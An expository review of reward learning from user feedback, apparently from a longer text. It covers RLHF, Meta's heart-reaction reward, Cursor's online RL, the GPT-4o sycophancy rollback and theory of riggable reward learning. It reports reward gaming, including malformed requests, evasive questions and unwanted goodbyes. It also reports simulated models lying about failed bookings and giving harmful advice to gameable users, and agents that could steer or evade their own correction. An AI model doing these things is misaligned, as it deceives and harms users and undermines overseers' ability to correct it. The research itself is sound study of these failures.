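The language model is the interactive system here, and the reward model's score is the inferred reward. ISO infers a reward from whole sequences of choices by assuming that users plan ahead. Training on reactions doesn't need that assumption because it treats each reaction as a rating of one answer, but someone has to decide beforehand which reactions count as good.

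In the third step, developers usually maximize

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Here $x$ is the conversation so far, $y$ is the answer, $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a copy of it from before training. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the two models' answers differ, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for that difference. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the mathematics, gives the best policy, which multiplies each answer's original probability by $\exp(r(x,y)/\lambda)$ and rescales the results to sum to one. With $\lambda = 0.1$, if one answer scores 0.5 more than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's grows by a factor of about 148. A small error in the reward model can therefore change much of what users see.

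### Why the reward model needs fresh judgements

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used an early version of the loop to train simulated robots and Atari players rather than language models. Three processes ran at the same time. In the first, the robot or player acted and learned from the current reward estimate. In the second, a program picked pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and a person said which clip was better. In the third, the reward estimate changed to fit all the comparisons so far.

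Christiano and colleagues fitted the reward by applying the Boltzmann model to the estimated total reward of each clip. They also assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, because people sometimes make mistakes even when the better clip is obvious. Robots trained on 700 human comparisons did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. One robot also learned to do backflips, a task with no ready-made reward, from 900 comparisons made in under an hour.

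Christiano and colleagues tested whether the timing of the comparisons mattered by collecting them all at the beginning of training, and the results were poor. In Pong, some players learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so they kept up the same volley endlessly. The reward estimate had captured only part of the true reward, because the player moved on to situations that the early clips didn't cover. A beginner at Pong loses many points and scores few, so the early clips probably contained little evidence about scoring.

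This test used computer-generated comparisons based on the game's true score. It is good evidence that a changing policy needs new data, but it did not test people whose own reactions change. The human judges in the other experiments were mostly contractors following a short description of the task, and a video of a simulated robot offers few ways to flatter or mislead them.

### Alternating rewards and policies from demonstrations

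New human judgements cost money, so researchers have looked for ways to keep updating the reward without them. One way starts from demonstrations, which are prompts with good answers already attached. Zeng and colleagues describe it as inverse reinforcement learning, since the aim is to find a reward whose best policy would make the demonstrated answers as likely as possible. Each round has three steps:

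1. The language model writes its own answer $y'$ to each prompt.
2. The reward model changes to score the demonstrated answer $y$ above $y'$, by maximizing the average of $\log \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$.
3. The language model trains on the new reward, with the penalty for drifting from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

Unlike in ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback, training alternates between the reward model and the policy, and the demonstrated answer always counts as better than the policy's. Guided Dialog Policy Learning has the same structure, but uses the clerks' actions instead of demonstrated answers.

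An example, which is not in the survey, shows why each update should be small. Suppose experts answer a prompt with A 73% of the time and with B otherwise, the original model gives each answer half the time, and $\lambda = 1$. In the first round, the best-fitting reward for A is about 1 higher than for B, and the best policy for that reward gives A 73% of the time. In the second round, the model's answers match the experts', so the best-fitting reward is the same for A and B. The penalty then returns the model to giving each answer half the time, and the cycle repeats.

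The survey's formulas solve each step completely, which would cause this cycle. If each round only slightly adjusts the previous reward, the model converges to giving A 62% of the time with $\lambda = 1$ and 71% with $\lambda = 0.1$, rather than exactly 73%.

Zeng and colleagues tested two rounds on a model with 7 billion parameters. Its score on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions marked out of 10, rose from 5.37 to 6.33 and then to 6.60. A rival method that trains the language model directly on the same kind of pairs, with no separate reward model, reached 6.16 and then fell to 3.29. However, the demonstrations came from UltraChat, a collection of conversations that a language model generated. The reward therefore measures how closely an answer resembles another chatbot's and does not take anyone's reaction to it into account.

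### Mutual-Taught: treating newer answers as better

In *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models*, Shi, Huang and colleagues (2025) start with a reward model already trained on preferences and update it using the language model's own progress. Their approach follows the structure of expectation-maximization, a statistical method that alternates between estimating something hidden, in this case the ideal distribution of answers, and refitting a model to the estimate.

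**The E-step** updates the language model. The language model writes five answers to each prompt, the reward model ranks them, and training makes the preferred answers more likely and the rejected ones less likely.

**The M-step** updates the reward model. For each prompt, it pairs an answer from the new language model with one from the old. It labels the new answer as better, without a human check, on the grounds that the language model has just been trained to produce better answers.

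That isn't always true, so Shi and colleagues add safeguards. They save several versions of the language model during the E-step and keep the one whose answers most often outscore the old model's on 2,000 test prompts. If even that version outscores the old model on less than 60% of the prompts, they stop the loop. In the M-step, they discard pairs in which the current reward model scores the new answer much lower than the old one. They also mix in pairs from the first E-step so that the reward model retains what it learned earlier.

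Training used about 60,000 prompts for two language model updates, with a reward model update in between. The table gives the percentage of comparisons won against a GPT-4 model, with GPT-4 as the judge. The AlpacaEval 2 figures correct for answer length.

| | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Original 8-billion-parameter model | 23.1 | 20.6 |
| Fixed reward model, one update | 33.6 | 30.3 |
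| Fixed reward model, three updates | 47.2 | 34.7 |
| Mutual-Taught, one update | 38.4 | 33.9 |
| Mutual-Taught, two updates | 54.1 | 38.4 |

Mutual-Taught did best on both tests. It was already ahead after one update, before the reward model had changed, so some of the lead must come from something other than updating the reward model, perhaps from choosing the best saved version. In a cleaner comparison, leaving the new-versus-old pairs out of the M-step lowered the final scores by 6.3 and 3.5 points.

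The reward model's average accuracy on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs with known preferences, also rose from 84.7% to 87.0%. Nearly all of the gain was in reasoning, where accuracy rose from 86.4% to 95.7%. The updated reward model also helped train a different language model, which won 46.8% of its AlpacaEval 2 comparisons instead of 42.0%.

The loop's weakness is that it gets no new information about what people want. If the original reward model scores cheerful farewells too highly, the E-step produces more of them and the M-step labels the cheerful answers as better. Both safeguards rely on the reward model's scores, so neither would correct this error. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the models may over-optimize if the rounds continue without limit.

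### Fitting a reward to hearts

At Meta, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict which of the Meta AI chatbot's messages users would react to with a heart. Users give hearts to only about 0.1% of messages, so they raised the share to 10% in the training set of a million examples to give the model enough hearts to learn from.

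They chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week. A 10-percentage-point higher rate of giving hearts was associated with 8% higher odds of staying, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. This is a correlation, and people who like the chatbot for other reasons may both give hearts and come back.

The reward model's average score also had a correlation of 0.95 with the real heart rate across ten versions of the chatbot. None of those versions had trained on the score, so the correlation may not hold for a chatbot that has learned to raise it.

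Han and colleagues then trained three chatbots that differed only in the weight given to predicted hearts during training. All three also had rewards for helpfulness and safety, based on paid judges' preferences, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. Each chatbot answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| Weight on hearts | Change in heart rate | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
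|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The largest gain is about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages. Its 95% confidence interval is roughly 19% to 37%, and the smaller gain's is 1% to 19%. Both intervals were calculated as if every prompt were independent, but one person may send many, so the real uncertainty is greater.

The chatbots became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The one with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to users who hadn't finished. People often give a heart as they leave, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one in the training data. The reward model had learned to favour goodbyes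 as a sign that a pleasant conversation was ending, and the chatbot learned to produce them.

When the rate of heart reactions rose by 28%, the chatbot's helpfulness score fell by 16%, although Han and colleagues write in their introduction that the rate rose by up to 28% "while maintaining helpfulness and safety". They prefer the version with the lower weight. One round of language model training took one to two days on 256 processors. They measured reactions to the new chatbots but didn't refit the reward model to those reactions, so the experiment covers one pass of the loop. A refit might have lowered the score for unwanted farewells, if users stopped rewarding them.

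### What users write next

Users rarely give hearts, but dissatisfied users often explain what was wrong. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used a language model to classify the user messages in WildChat, a set of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. About 26.5% of the messages repeated or refined an earlier request and included some feedback, such as a request for more detail. Only 1.25% expressed praise or satisfaction.

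Their first method has a language model rewrite the unsatisfactory answer in light of the complaint, then trains the model to prefer the rewrite to the original. The second, for requests without a follow-up, generates 64 answers and uses a reward model to rank them. The reward model also gets a summary of the user's tastes from past conversations, so the inferred reward can differ from person to person, unlike ISO's.

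In a mathematics test, Jin and colleagues simulated users who pointed out the faulty step in a solution without correcting it. Training on the rewritten solutions raised average accuracy across four benchmarks from 26.5% to 31.8%. This shows how much it can help to point out where an answer fails, although the simulated users were always right about the mistake.

The data for the other tests came from real people but were fixed in advance. To avoid training on ChatGPT's output, Jin and colleagues also replaced its answers with ones from a smaller model, so the users' complaints were about answers no longer in the data.

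### Rewarding the reaction itself

Cursor, which makes a code editor, uses a shorter loop for its autocomplete model, Tab. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, September 2025) explains that Cursor trains the model directly on whether programmers accept its suggestions, without a reward model.

In their simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

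$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25.$$

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when $p$ is above 25%. The real reward also depends on the length of the suggestion and whether it leads to others.

Training makes rewarded suggestions more likely and penalized ones less likely. The calculation is correct only for suggestions from the current version of the model, so Cursor has to release each new version of Tab to users before the next training step. Releasing a version and collecting the data takes 1.5 to 2 hours. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, so even that short period yields a lot of data.

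The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since $0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$, the total number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, assuming equal use of the editor. The model improved mainly by leaving out suggestions that people would have rejected.

Cursor's method uses users' actual decisions to accept suggestions, so it avoids the errors that Meta's reward model can make when predicting whether a user will react with a heart. But the reward model lets Meta test many answers without showing them to users, whereas Cursor can learn about a suggestion only by showing it to someone.

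With both methods, a user's reaction can differ from what the user wanted. Cursor's method also doesn't infer the user's reward, because the designers chose the values 0.75 and −0.25 themselves. It is closer to an automated version of optimizing for clicks. The designers must also decide what counts as a rejection. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source imitation in which the editor reports a rejection if the user doesn't press Tab within 10 seconds or starts editing something else. A programmer who spends longer than that reading the suggestion would count as rejecting it.

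### A coding agent that avoided bad marks

Cursor later applied the approach to Composer, an agent that edits code and runs commands. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues reported in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that they could release a new version as often as every five hours. In each cycle, they derive rewards from billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from users' sessions, update the model, and test it on benchmarks before release.

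In a live comparison, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues give no margins of error. These measures closely resemble the reactions used for training, so they aren't independent evidence that the code got better.

One of the two ways Composer learned to avoid penalties was to issue malformed requests on tasks where it was likely to fail. Composer has to issue a correctly formed request to read a file or run a command, and Cursor originally left sessions with malformed requests out of the training data, so they weren't penalized. Cursor fixed this by counting malformed requests as failures.

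The other case was harder to spot. Part of the reward depended on Composer's edits, so Composer could avoid the risk of a bad edit by asking the user a question instead. Questions are useful when a request is unclear, but the reward never gave Composer a reason to stop asking them. Its rate of editing fell sharply until the engineers noticed and changed the formula. Tab can similarly avoid risk by showing nothing, which is the intended behaviour for autocomplete, but an agent is of little use if it doesn't edit code.

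Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are more likely than a simulated test to catch a model gaming its reward, because people who need working code will object. They compare each case of gaming to a bug report. This is plausible for programming, where a bad edit tends to cause visible trouble, but less so where users enjoy the answer or can't tell that anything is wrong.

### Models that learn whom to manipulate

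Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied those situations with simulated users. They started with an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 that already had safety training. In each round, the model talked to the users, another language model produced the users' ratings, and the conversations with especially good or bad ratings became training data. They used Kahneman-Tversky optimization, which trains directly on labels such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down, so, as with Tab, there was no separate reward model whose errors could explain the results.

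There were four kinds of conversation, with about 128,000 different starting points:

| Situation | What earned good ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| A user in a therapy-like chat wants to do something harmful | Support for the plan | To encourage drug use, theft or violence |
| A booking fails, but the user can't see the error | Not mentioning the error | To lie that it had worked, or talk the user out of the trip |
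| A user is unsure about a harmful act, such as trying smoking | A pleasant experience after going ahead | To leave out the risks and nudge the user towards it |
| A user asks about politics | Agreement | To endorse even extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. The same thing happened with models of up to 27 billion parameters from another family, Gemma 2.

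Because it would be unrealistic for every user in the therapy conversations to reward bad advice, Williams and colleagues made only some of them "gameable", and gave the model background information that made these users seem gullible or overdependent. When only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to give them harmful encouragement while advising everyone else properly. It also learned to do this when the background didn't describe the gameable users as gullible.

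Suppose 2% of users are gameable and give 1 point only to harmful answers, while the others give 1 point only to good answers. A model that always answers well averages 0.98, and one that always answers harmfully averages 0.02. A model that can tell the two groups apart and gives each the answers it rewards averages 1. Training therefore favours harmful answers for the 2%, although they raise the average rating only from 0.98 to 1.

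Two remedies worked only in part. Mixing ordinary safety data into the training data, up to 75% of the total, did little to reduce the harm. Using a stronger language model as a judge to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In the booking task, however, the model stopped lying about the booking and learned to discourage the user from making one, which the judge was less likely to recognize as harmful. In the therapy and political conversations, the judge removed most of the bad examples, but the model still learned from the borderline ones that remained.

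Standard tests would not have detected the harmful behaviour. The trained models often scored no worse than the original on benchmarks for flattery and toxic language, and when 2% of users were gameable, their scores did not differ from the original's. Adding safety data improved the benchmark scores even where it didn't fix the behaviour. When Williams and colleagues had a model write out its reasoning before answering, it almost always justified the harmful advice by saying it was for the user's own good.

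The main limitation is that language models played the users, with instructions that made some of them reward harm. The study therefore shows what training does if such users exist, but not how common they are. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the smoking scenario in particular is unrealistic. The study didn't include real users because repeatedly deploying such models to them would have been expensive and ethically difficult.

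Models in live systems at Meta and Cursor have since learned to game real people's reactions as well. Their unwanted goodbyes and evasive questions are much milder than encouraging drug use. But the published gains are averages over large numbers of users or conversations, so harm to 2% of people would barely change them. The models also influence the data they learn from, a problem that has its own formal theory.

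### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known failure with real users came a few months after that study. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The new version flattered users and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt late on 27 April and began restoring the old version the next day. The rollback took about 24 hours.

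The update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, and had also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI considers the ratings useful in general, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But ratings can favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

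The ratings are therefore one suspected cause among several. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and gave no measurements of what each change contributed. It also didn't explain how it turned ratings into a reward. During training the model writes new answers that no user has rated, so the reward was presumably a predicted rating, as at Meta.

The checks before release failed in a way that fits the simulated study. OpenAI's automated tests looked good, but they included no release test for flattery. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, while users in a small trial seemed to like it. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so this one was poorly suited to catching a model that had learned to earn a thumbs-up. OpenAI released the model because of the good test and trial results, despite the testers' concerns, and later called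 this the wrong decision.

OpenAI promised to add tests for flattery and to block releases over behaviour problems, even when user trials look good. Its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. That would address ratings that users give in a moment of pleasure and later regret. It is also harder to do. Han and colleagues found that very long-term signals, such as whether a user stays with the chatbot, can be much harder to predict from its answers than heart reactions are.

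## When the optimizer can influence what it learns

A chatbot that learns to collect hearts changes the conversations its next reward model would learn from, although it isn't trained to do so. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies an agent that can make such changes deliberately. The agent learns its reward function while optimizing for it and knows how its actions affect the learning, so it can raise its score by steering the learning towards a reward that is easy to satisfy.

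### A child who asks a parent about a career

In their main example, a child is deciding whether to value becoming a banker or a doctor. The child asks one parent and takes the answer as final. Banking is easier to succeed at, so the child scores 10 after adopting the banker reward but only 1 after adopting the doctor reward.

In general, a *learning process* turns the agent's complete history $h$ of actions and observations into a probability $P(R \mid h)$ for each reward function $R$. The agent chooses the policy $\pi$ that maximizes

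$$\sum_h P(h \mid \pi) \sum_R P(R \mid h)\, R(h).$$

The history affects both which reward function applies and what score that function gives. An agent can therefore get a high score by doing well or by ending up with a reward function that gives high scores more easily.

A process is *riggable* if the agent's policy affects the expected reward function, which is the average of the possible reward functions weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor". Asking the mother then always leads to the banker reward and asking the father to the doctor reward, so the child is choosing a reward instead of learning one.

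A process is *unriggable* if, from every point in the history, the expected reward function is the same whatever the agent does. This holds if the parents answer independently, each with a 50% chance of saying "banker", because the banker reward then has a 50% probability whichever parent the child asks.

A process is *uninfluenceable* if the reward depends only on facts that the agent can't change. There must be a fixed probability $P(R \mid \mu)$ for each possible world $\mu$, and the agent's history may only provide evidence about which world it is in:

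$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h).$$

This holds if the parents always agree and the child doesn't know which career they favour, because either parent's answer then reveals the same fact. It also holds for the robot in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, because the human's goal is fixed before the robot acts.

Parents who answer independently don't meet this condition. In the world where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", if the child asks the mother, the banker reward becomes certain, so its probability must be 1. But if the child asks the father, the doctor reward becomes certain, so the banker reward's probability in the same world must be 0, and no fixed probability can be both.

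### What the theorems guarantee

Armstrong and colleagues prove that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an agent can still manipulate some unriggable processes. In their chess example, a coin toss decides an agent's colour and its goal. After heads, it plays white and gets a reward of 1 if white wins. After tails, it plays black and gets a reward of 1 if black wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two goals without swapping the colours. Each goal has a probability of one half either way, so the process is unriggable. But the agent does best to swap the goals, because losing a game on purpose is much easier than winning one.

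There is also a partial converse. For any unriggable process, one can construct an uninfluenceable process with the same probabilities of observations and the same expected reward function after every complete history. The two processes therefore have the same optimal policies. The construction may need more possible worlds and some odd reward functions. With independent parents, for example, it can use these:

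| What the parents would say | Reward in the constructed process |
|---|---|
| Both "banker" | 1.5 × banker − 0.5 × doctor |
| Both "doctor" | 1.5 × doctor − 0.5 × banker |
| One of each | 0.5 × banker + 0.5 × doctor |

If the mother says "banker", the father is equally likely to agree or disagree, and the average of the rewards for those two cases equals the banker reward. But neither parent recommended a reward that penalizes the child for succeeding as a doctor.

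The converse applies to the chess agent too, so an agent with an uninfluenceable process may still swap the goals and lose on purpose. An uninfluenceable process makes the reward depend on facts the agent can't control, but the designers still have to choose the right facts.

### Giving up reward for certain

A riggable process can make an agent accept a loss that none of its possible reward functions would justify. Suppose the mother will say "banker", the father will say "doctor", and asking the mother now costs 1 under both reward functions:

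| | Score under the banker reward | Score under the doctor reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 |

Asking the father scores 1 more than asking the mother under either reward. But the child asks the mother, because it then adopts the banker reward and scores 9, whereas if it asked the father it would adopt the doctor reward and score 1.

Armstrong and colleagues say that a policy *sacrifices reward with certainty* if, from some point in the history, its best possible outcome is worse than another policy's worst possible outcome under every reward function the process could produce. They prove that an optimal policy for an unriggable process never does this.

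By the theorem, a process is riggable if and only if some *affine relabelling* of its reward functions would make the optimal policy sacrifice reward with certainty. An affine relabelling replaces each reward function with another, keeps distinct functions distinct, and preserves weighted averages. For example, it could subtract 1 from both rewards whenever the child asks the mother. Without that penalty, the process is just as riggable, but the child loses nothing by asking her. So an agent with a riggable process won't always sacrifice reward, but the structure of the process allows it, and only the particular reward functions can prevent it.

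### Asking what people would have said

The proposed remedy is to have the agent maximize the reward it would have learned under a fixed default policy, instead of the one it actually learns. Armstrong and colleagues explain this with a reward written on paper in an envelope. An agent told to maximize whatever the envelope will contain in an hour can write its own reward, but it gains nothing by doing so if it is told to maximize what the envelope would have contained if nobody had switched it on.

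Formally, for a default policy $\pi_0$, the probability of each reward function in world $\mu$ becomes

$$P(R \mid \mu) = \sum_h P(h \mid \pi_0, \mu)\, P(R \mid h).$$

The agent's real policy doesn't appear in this formula, so the new process is uninfluenceable even if the original wasn't. If the default is to ask the mother, the child adopts the reward she would recommend, and doesn't need to ask if they already know her answer.

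A small simulation compares this *counterfactual* agent with a standard one, both trained by Q-learning, a common reinforcement learning method. The agent moves on a 12-square grid. Money to the north is worth 10 under the banker reward, and a stethoscope to the south is worth 1 under the doctor reward. The father is one step away and the mother is two. Each step subtracts 0.1 under both rewards. If the standard agent asks neither parent, it weights the two rewards equally. The mother's answer counts as correct, so an agent's true score can differ from the nominal score it maximizes.

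| What the parents would say | Standard agent, nominal | Standard agent, true | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent answers | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Always the same, but unknown | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, both agents know that the mother will say "banker". The counterfactual agent goes straight to the money, but the standard agent walks to the mother first, because it gives the banker reward full weight only after she actually answers. The detour tells it nothing new and lowers its reward by 0.4.

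When both parents would say "doctor", the standard agent doesn't ask them. An answer would leave it with the doctor reward, but if it doesn't ask, it can still count half the value of the money. It takes the money for a nominal reward of 4.9, though under the doctor reward it receives only the penalty for taking a step.

With independent answers, the standard agent asks the father because he is nearer. It acts on the wrong answer whenever the parents disagree, which is half the time. Its low true score depends on the researchers' decision that the mother is right. If the father's answer were correct, the standard agent would get the full 5.2. The other two failures don't depend on that decision in the same way. The pointless check wastes steps under both rewards, and both parents would have told the second agent to become a doctor.

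### The cost of fixing the process in advance

The remedy requires a suitable default policy and a good prediction of what would have happened under it. For a search engine, the obvious default is to leave the original system unchanged and use the reward that its users' behaviour would have revealed. But, as with page R in the earlier example, that behaviour would provide little evidence about the value of pages that users never reach. A default that sometimes shows people unfamiliar pages would provide better evidence, but some of those pages would be bad.

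People may also want to correct the reward later. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) points out that a counterfactual agent may ignore a real correction if people wouldn't have made it under the default policy.

Armstrong and colleagues write that a process that people can modify while it runs will "almost certainly be riggable". They don't prove this, but it follows naturally from their definition. People decide whether to intervene based on what they see, and the agent's actions affect what they see. So if intervening would change the reward, the agent's actions affect the expected reward. For example, Cursor's engineers changed Composer's reward after noticing that it had almost stopped editing code. An agent that planned for such interventions could do better under its old reward by keeping its edit rate just high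 enough to avoid attention.

An unriggable process avoids this, but its designers must decide a lot in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". Armstrong and colleagues suggest looking for compromises that are almost unriggable but easier to modify.

### Influence without a plan

In each round, the Interactive System Optimizer (ISO) holds the inferred reward fixed while it optimizes the system. It therefore doesn't plan to change its reward, and a system scores no higher if it would lead to a more lenient estimate in the next round.

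Everitt and colleagues show why this matters in a grid where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the initial reward function favours rocks by mistake. The agent can visit the user, who corrects the function, or step on special squares that change it directly. The best behaviour depends on how the agent plans:

| How the agent plans | What it does |
|---|---|
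| It maximizes all the reward it will receive, including under changed functions | Makes both rocks and diamonds valuable, then collects both |
| It uses its current function, but expects a changed function to alter its later actions | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| It uses its current function and plans as if that function will stay the same | Accepts the correction and collects diamonds |

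The agent in the last row has no incentive to influence its reward function, as long as the function depends only on the state of the world and doesn't itself affect that state. ISO plans the same way within each round.

But a system can influence the next reward without an incentive to do so. With the inference formula printed in the ISO papers, for example, serving a page more often raises the next estimate of that page's reward. Over several rounds, the expected reward depends on which systems ISO has installed, so the learning process as a whole is riggable. ISO's protection is that no step chooses a system for its effect on later estimates.

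Nothing makes this *unplanned influence* favour lenient rewards in particular, but it can still do harm. *Planned influence* is more dangerous in one respect, because a capable planner will search for the change to the reward that most raises its score.

### When selection does the planning

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tests whether learners that aren't supposed to plan ahead ignore their influence on future data. The paper calls an incentive *hidden* if a learner behaves as though the incentive didn't exist.

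One test is a prisoner's dilemma that the learner plays against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting raises the immediate reward by 0.5 but lowers the reward on the next move by 1. A learner trained only on immediate reward should therefore defect, and a simple one did. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Many of the resulting learners cooperated, especially when the population was large and replacement frequent. Each learner still trained on immediate reward alone, but selection favoured those that were benefiting from their own earlier cooperation.

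A learner can fail even without this selection. In three of five runs, Q-learning that counted only immediate rewards kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. Because it usually repeated its last move, it mostly saw a reward of 0 for cooperating after cooperation and −0.5 for defecting after defection, which made cooperation look better for a single move than it was.

These results weaken the argument that ISO is safe because it doesn't plan. If a company runs ten versions of the loop for several months and copies whichever has the highest inferred reward, it may select the version that has made its users easiest to satisfy, even though no single step optimized for that. Ordinary tuning of a learning algorithm by comparing long-run results could have the same effect.

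Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. Showing an article increased a reader's interest in its topic, and readers who disliked the top article became less likely to return. The recommender's only task was to predict clicks. Population-based training made it accurate sooner, but also changed readers' interests faster and by more. At accuracies above 60%, population-based training caused more change than ordinary training did at the same accuracy.

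Readers also changed under ordinary training, because the researchers built that effect into the simulation. After a few hundred steps, one type of reader typically dominated the audience. Removing the incentive therefore reduces the change but doesn't stop it.

Their remedy, *context swapping*, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another learner benefits from the first one's influence. This worked well in the simple tests, except with some small populations, but not in the news simulation.

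### When ignoring the influence makes things worse

An optimizer that ignores its effect on the next reward can also reinforce errors in the reward. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, study language models whose reward model is retrained in rounds on judgements of their latest answers. In what they call *alignment collapse*, the language model favours answers that the reward model overrates, and the resulting data can reinforce the error. In their small simulations, this was particularly likely when the reward model was too simple to represent what people want.

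Their remedy gives the language model credit for how its answers will change the next reward model. In a simplified version, an answer $y$ with predicted reward $r(y)$ and true value $U(y)$ gets the adjusted score

$$r(y) - c\,\big(r(y) - U(y)\big)\,\lVert \nabla r(y) \rVert^2,$$

where $c$ sets the strength of the correction and $\lVert \nabla r(y) \rVert$ measures how sensitive the predicted reward is to the reward model's parameters. Overrated answers lose points and underrated ones gain them, in anticipation of the retraining. Since $U$ is unknown in practice, another version estimates the error from how much the reward model's predictions changed in its last update.

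Gauthier and colleagues tested both versions on a model with 1 billion parameters, using another language model in place of human judges. They compared each version with ordinary training on 817 questions. Excluding ties, the version with access to the true preferences won 63.2% of comparisons. The version that could work in practice made a small gain, winning 54.6%, with 242 wins, 201 losses and 374 ties.

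Planning ahead helps here because the judges have fixed preferences and report them correctly. An overrated answer will lose its high score at the next retraining, so a model that plans ahead gains little by relying on it. If the model could also sway its judges, planning ahead would give it an incentive to do so. Whether an optimizer should account for its influence therefore depends on whether it can corrupt the feedback as well as expose errors in it.

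Fixed preferences also make it easier for unplanned influence to stabilize. But Wolf and colleagues note that even with fixed preferences, the usual proof that repeated retraining reaches an equilibrium doesn't apply to such reward models, because a small change in the reward can greatly change the trained policy. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) proves other convergence results, which show that with suitable normalization or regularization, even a weak part of the data that doesn't depend on the model can overcome strong feedback from the model.

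For example, suppose each round's click scores are ten times the previous scores plus a small amount for the pages' real appeal, and the designers rescale the scores to the same overall size every round. Multiplying by ten keeps the scores' proportions the same, while adding the real appeal shifts them slightly toward the proportions of the real appeal, so the scores gradually come to reflect it. This only works if the real appeal stays the same.

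### Users whose reward changes

Using a system can change what people want. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) collect evidence from psychology and economics that people partly form their preferences through their choices. For instance, after choosing between two options, people often value the chosen one more than before, especially if their initial preference was weak. A recommender that gets someone to pick a programme may therefore strengthen the preference it later infers.

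Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, add this to the Markov decision process. The user has a changeable state of mind $\theta$, which determines the reward $R_\theta$, and the system's actions can affect it:

$$T(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t).$$

In their example, Bob doesn't want a recommender to show him conspiracy theories, but seeing one would turn him into a conspiracy theorist who wants more. The first exposure is worth −100 to him and each later one +100, so a system that adds up his reactions as they occur gains by converting him if it plans at least three steps ahead. Bob would reject this policy before his conversion but endorse it afterward.

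Knowing both of Bob's reward functions perfectly doesn't settle which one to serve. Nor does the mathematics, since the same numbers could describe someone who hates piano lessons at first and later loves them, and many people would approve of that influence. "Serve the user's reward" therefore has no single meaning once the reward can change. Carroll and colleagues compare eight:

| Whose judgement counts | Main cost |
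|---|---|
| The user's at each moment | Rewards the system for making users easier to please |
| The user's at the end | Ignores earlier objections, so any change that users later endorse is acceptable |
| The user's at the start | Can lock in old preferences or make the later user miserable |
| The user's as it would have developed without the system | Gives no credit for helping users develop better preferences than they otherwise would |
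| The user's at each moment, with no influence on how preferences develop | May leave the system almost nothing it can do |
| The user's at the next step only | Allows quick manipulation and makes the system less capable |
| One version of the user that the designer selects | Requires the designer to decide which version is right |
| Every version of the user, none of whom may be worse off than without the system | Often permits only doing nothing |

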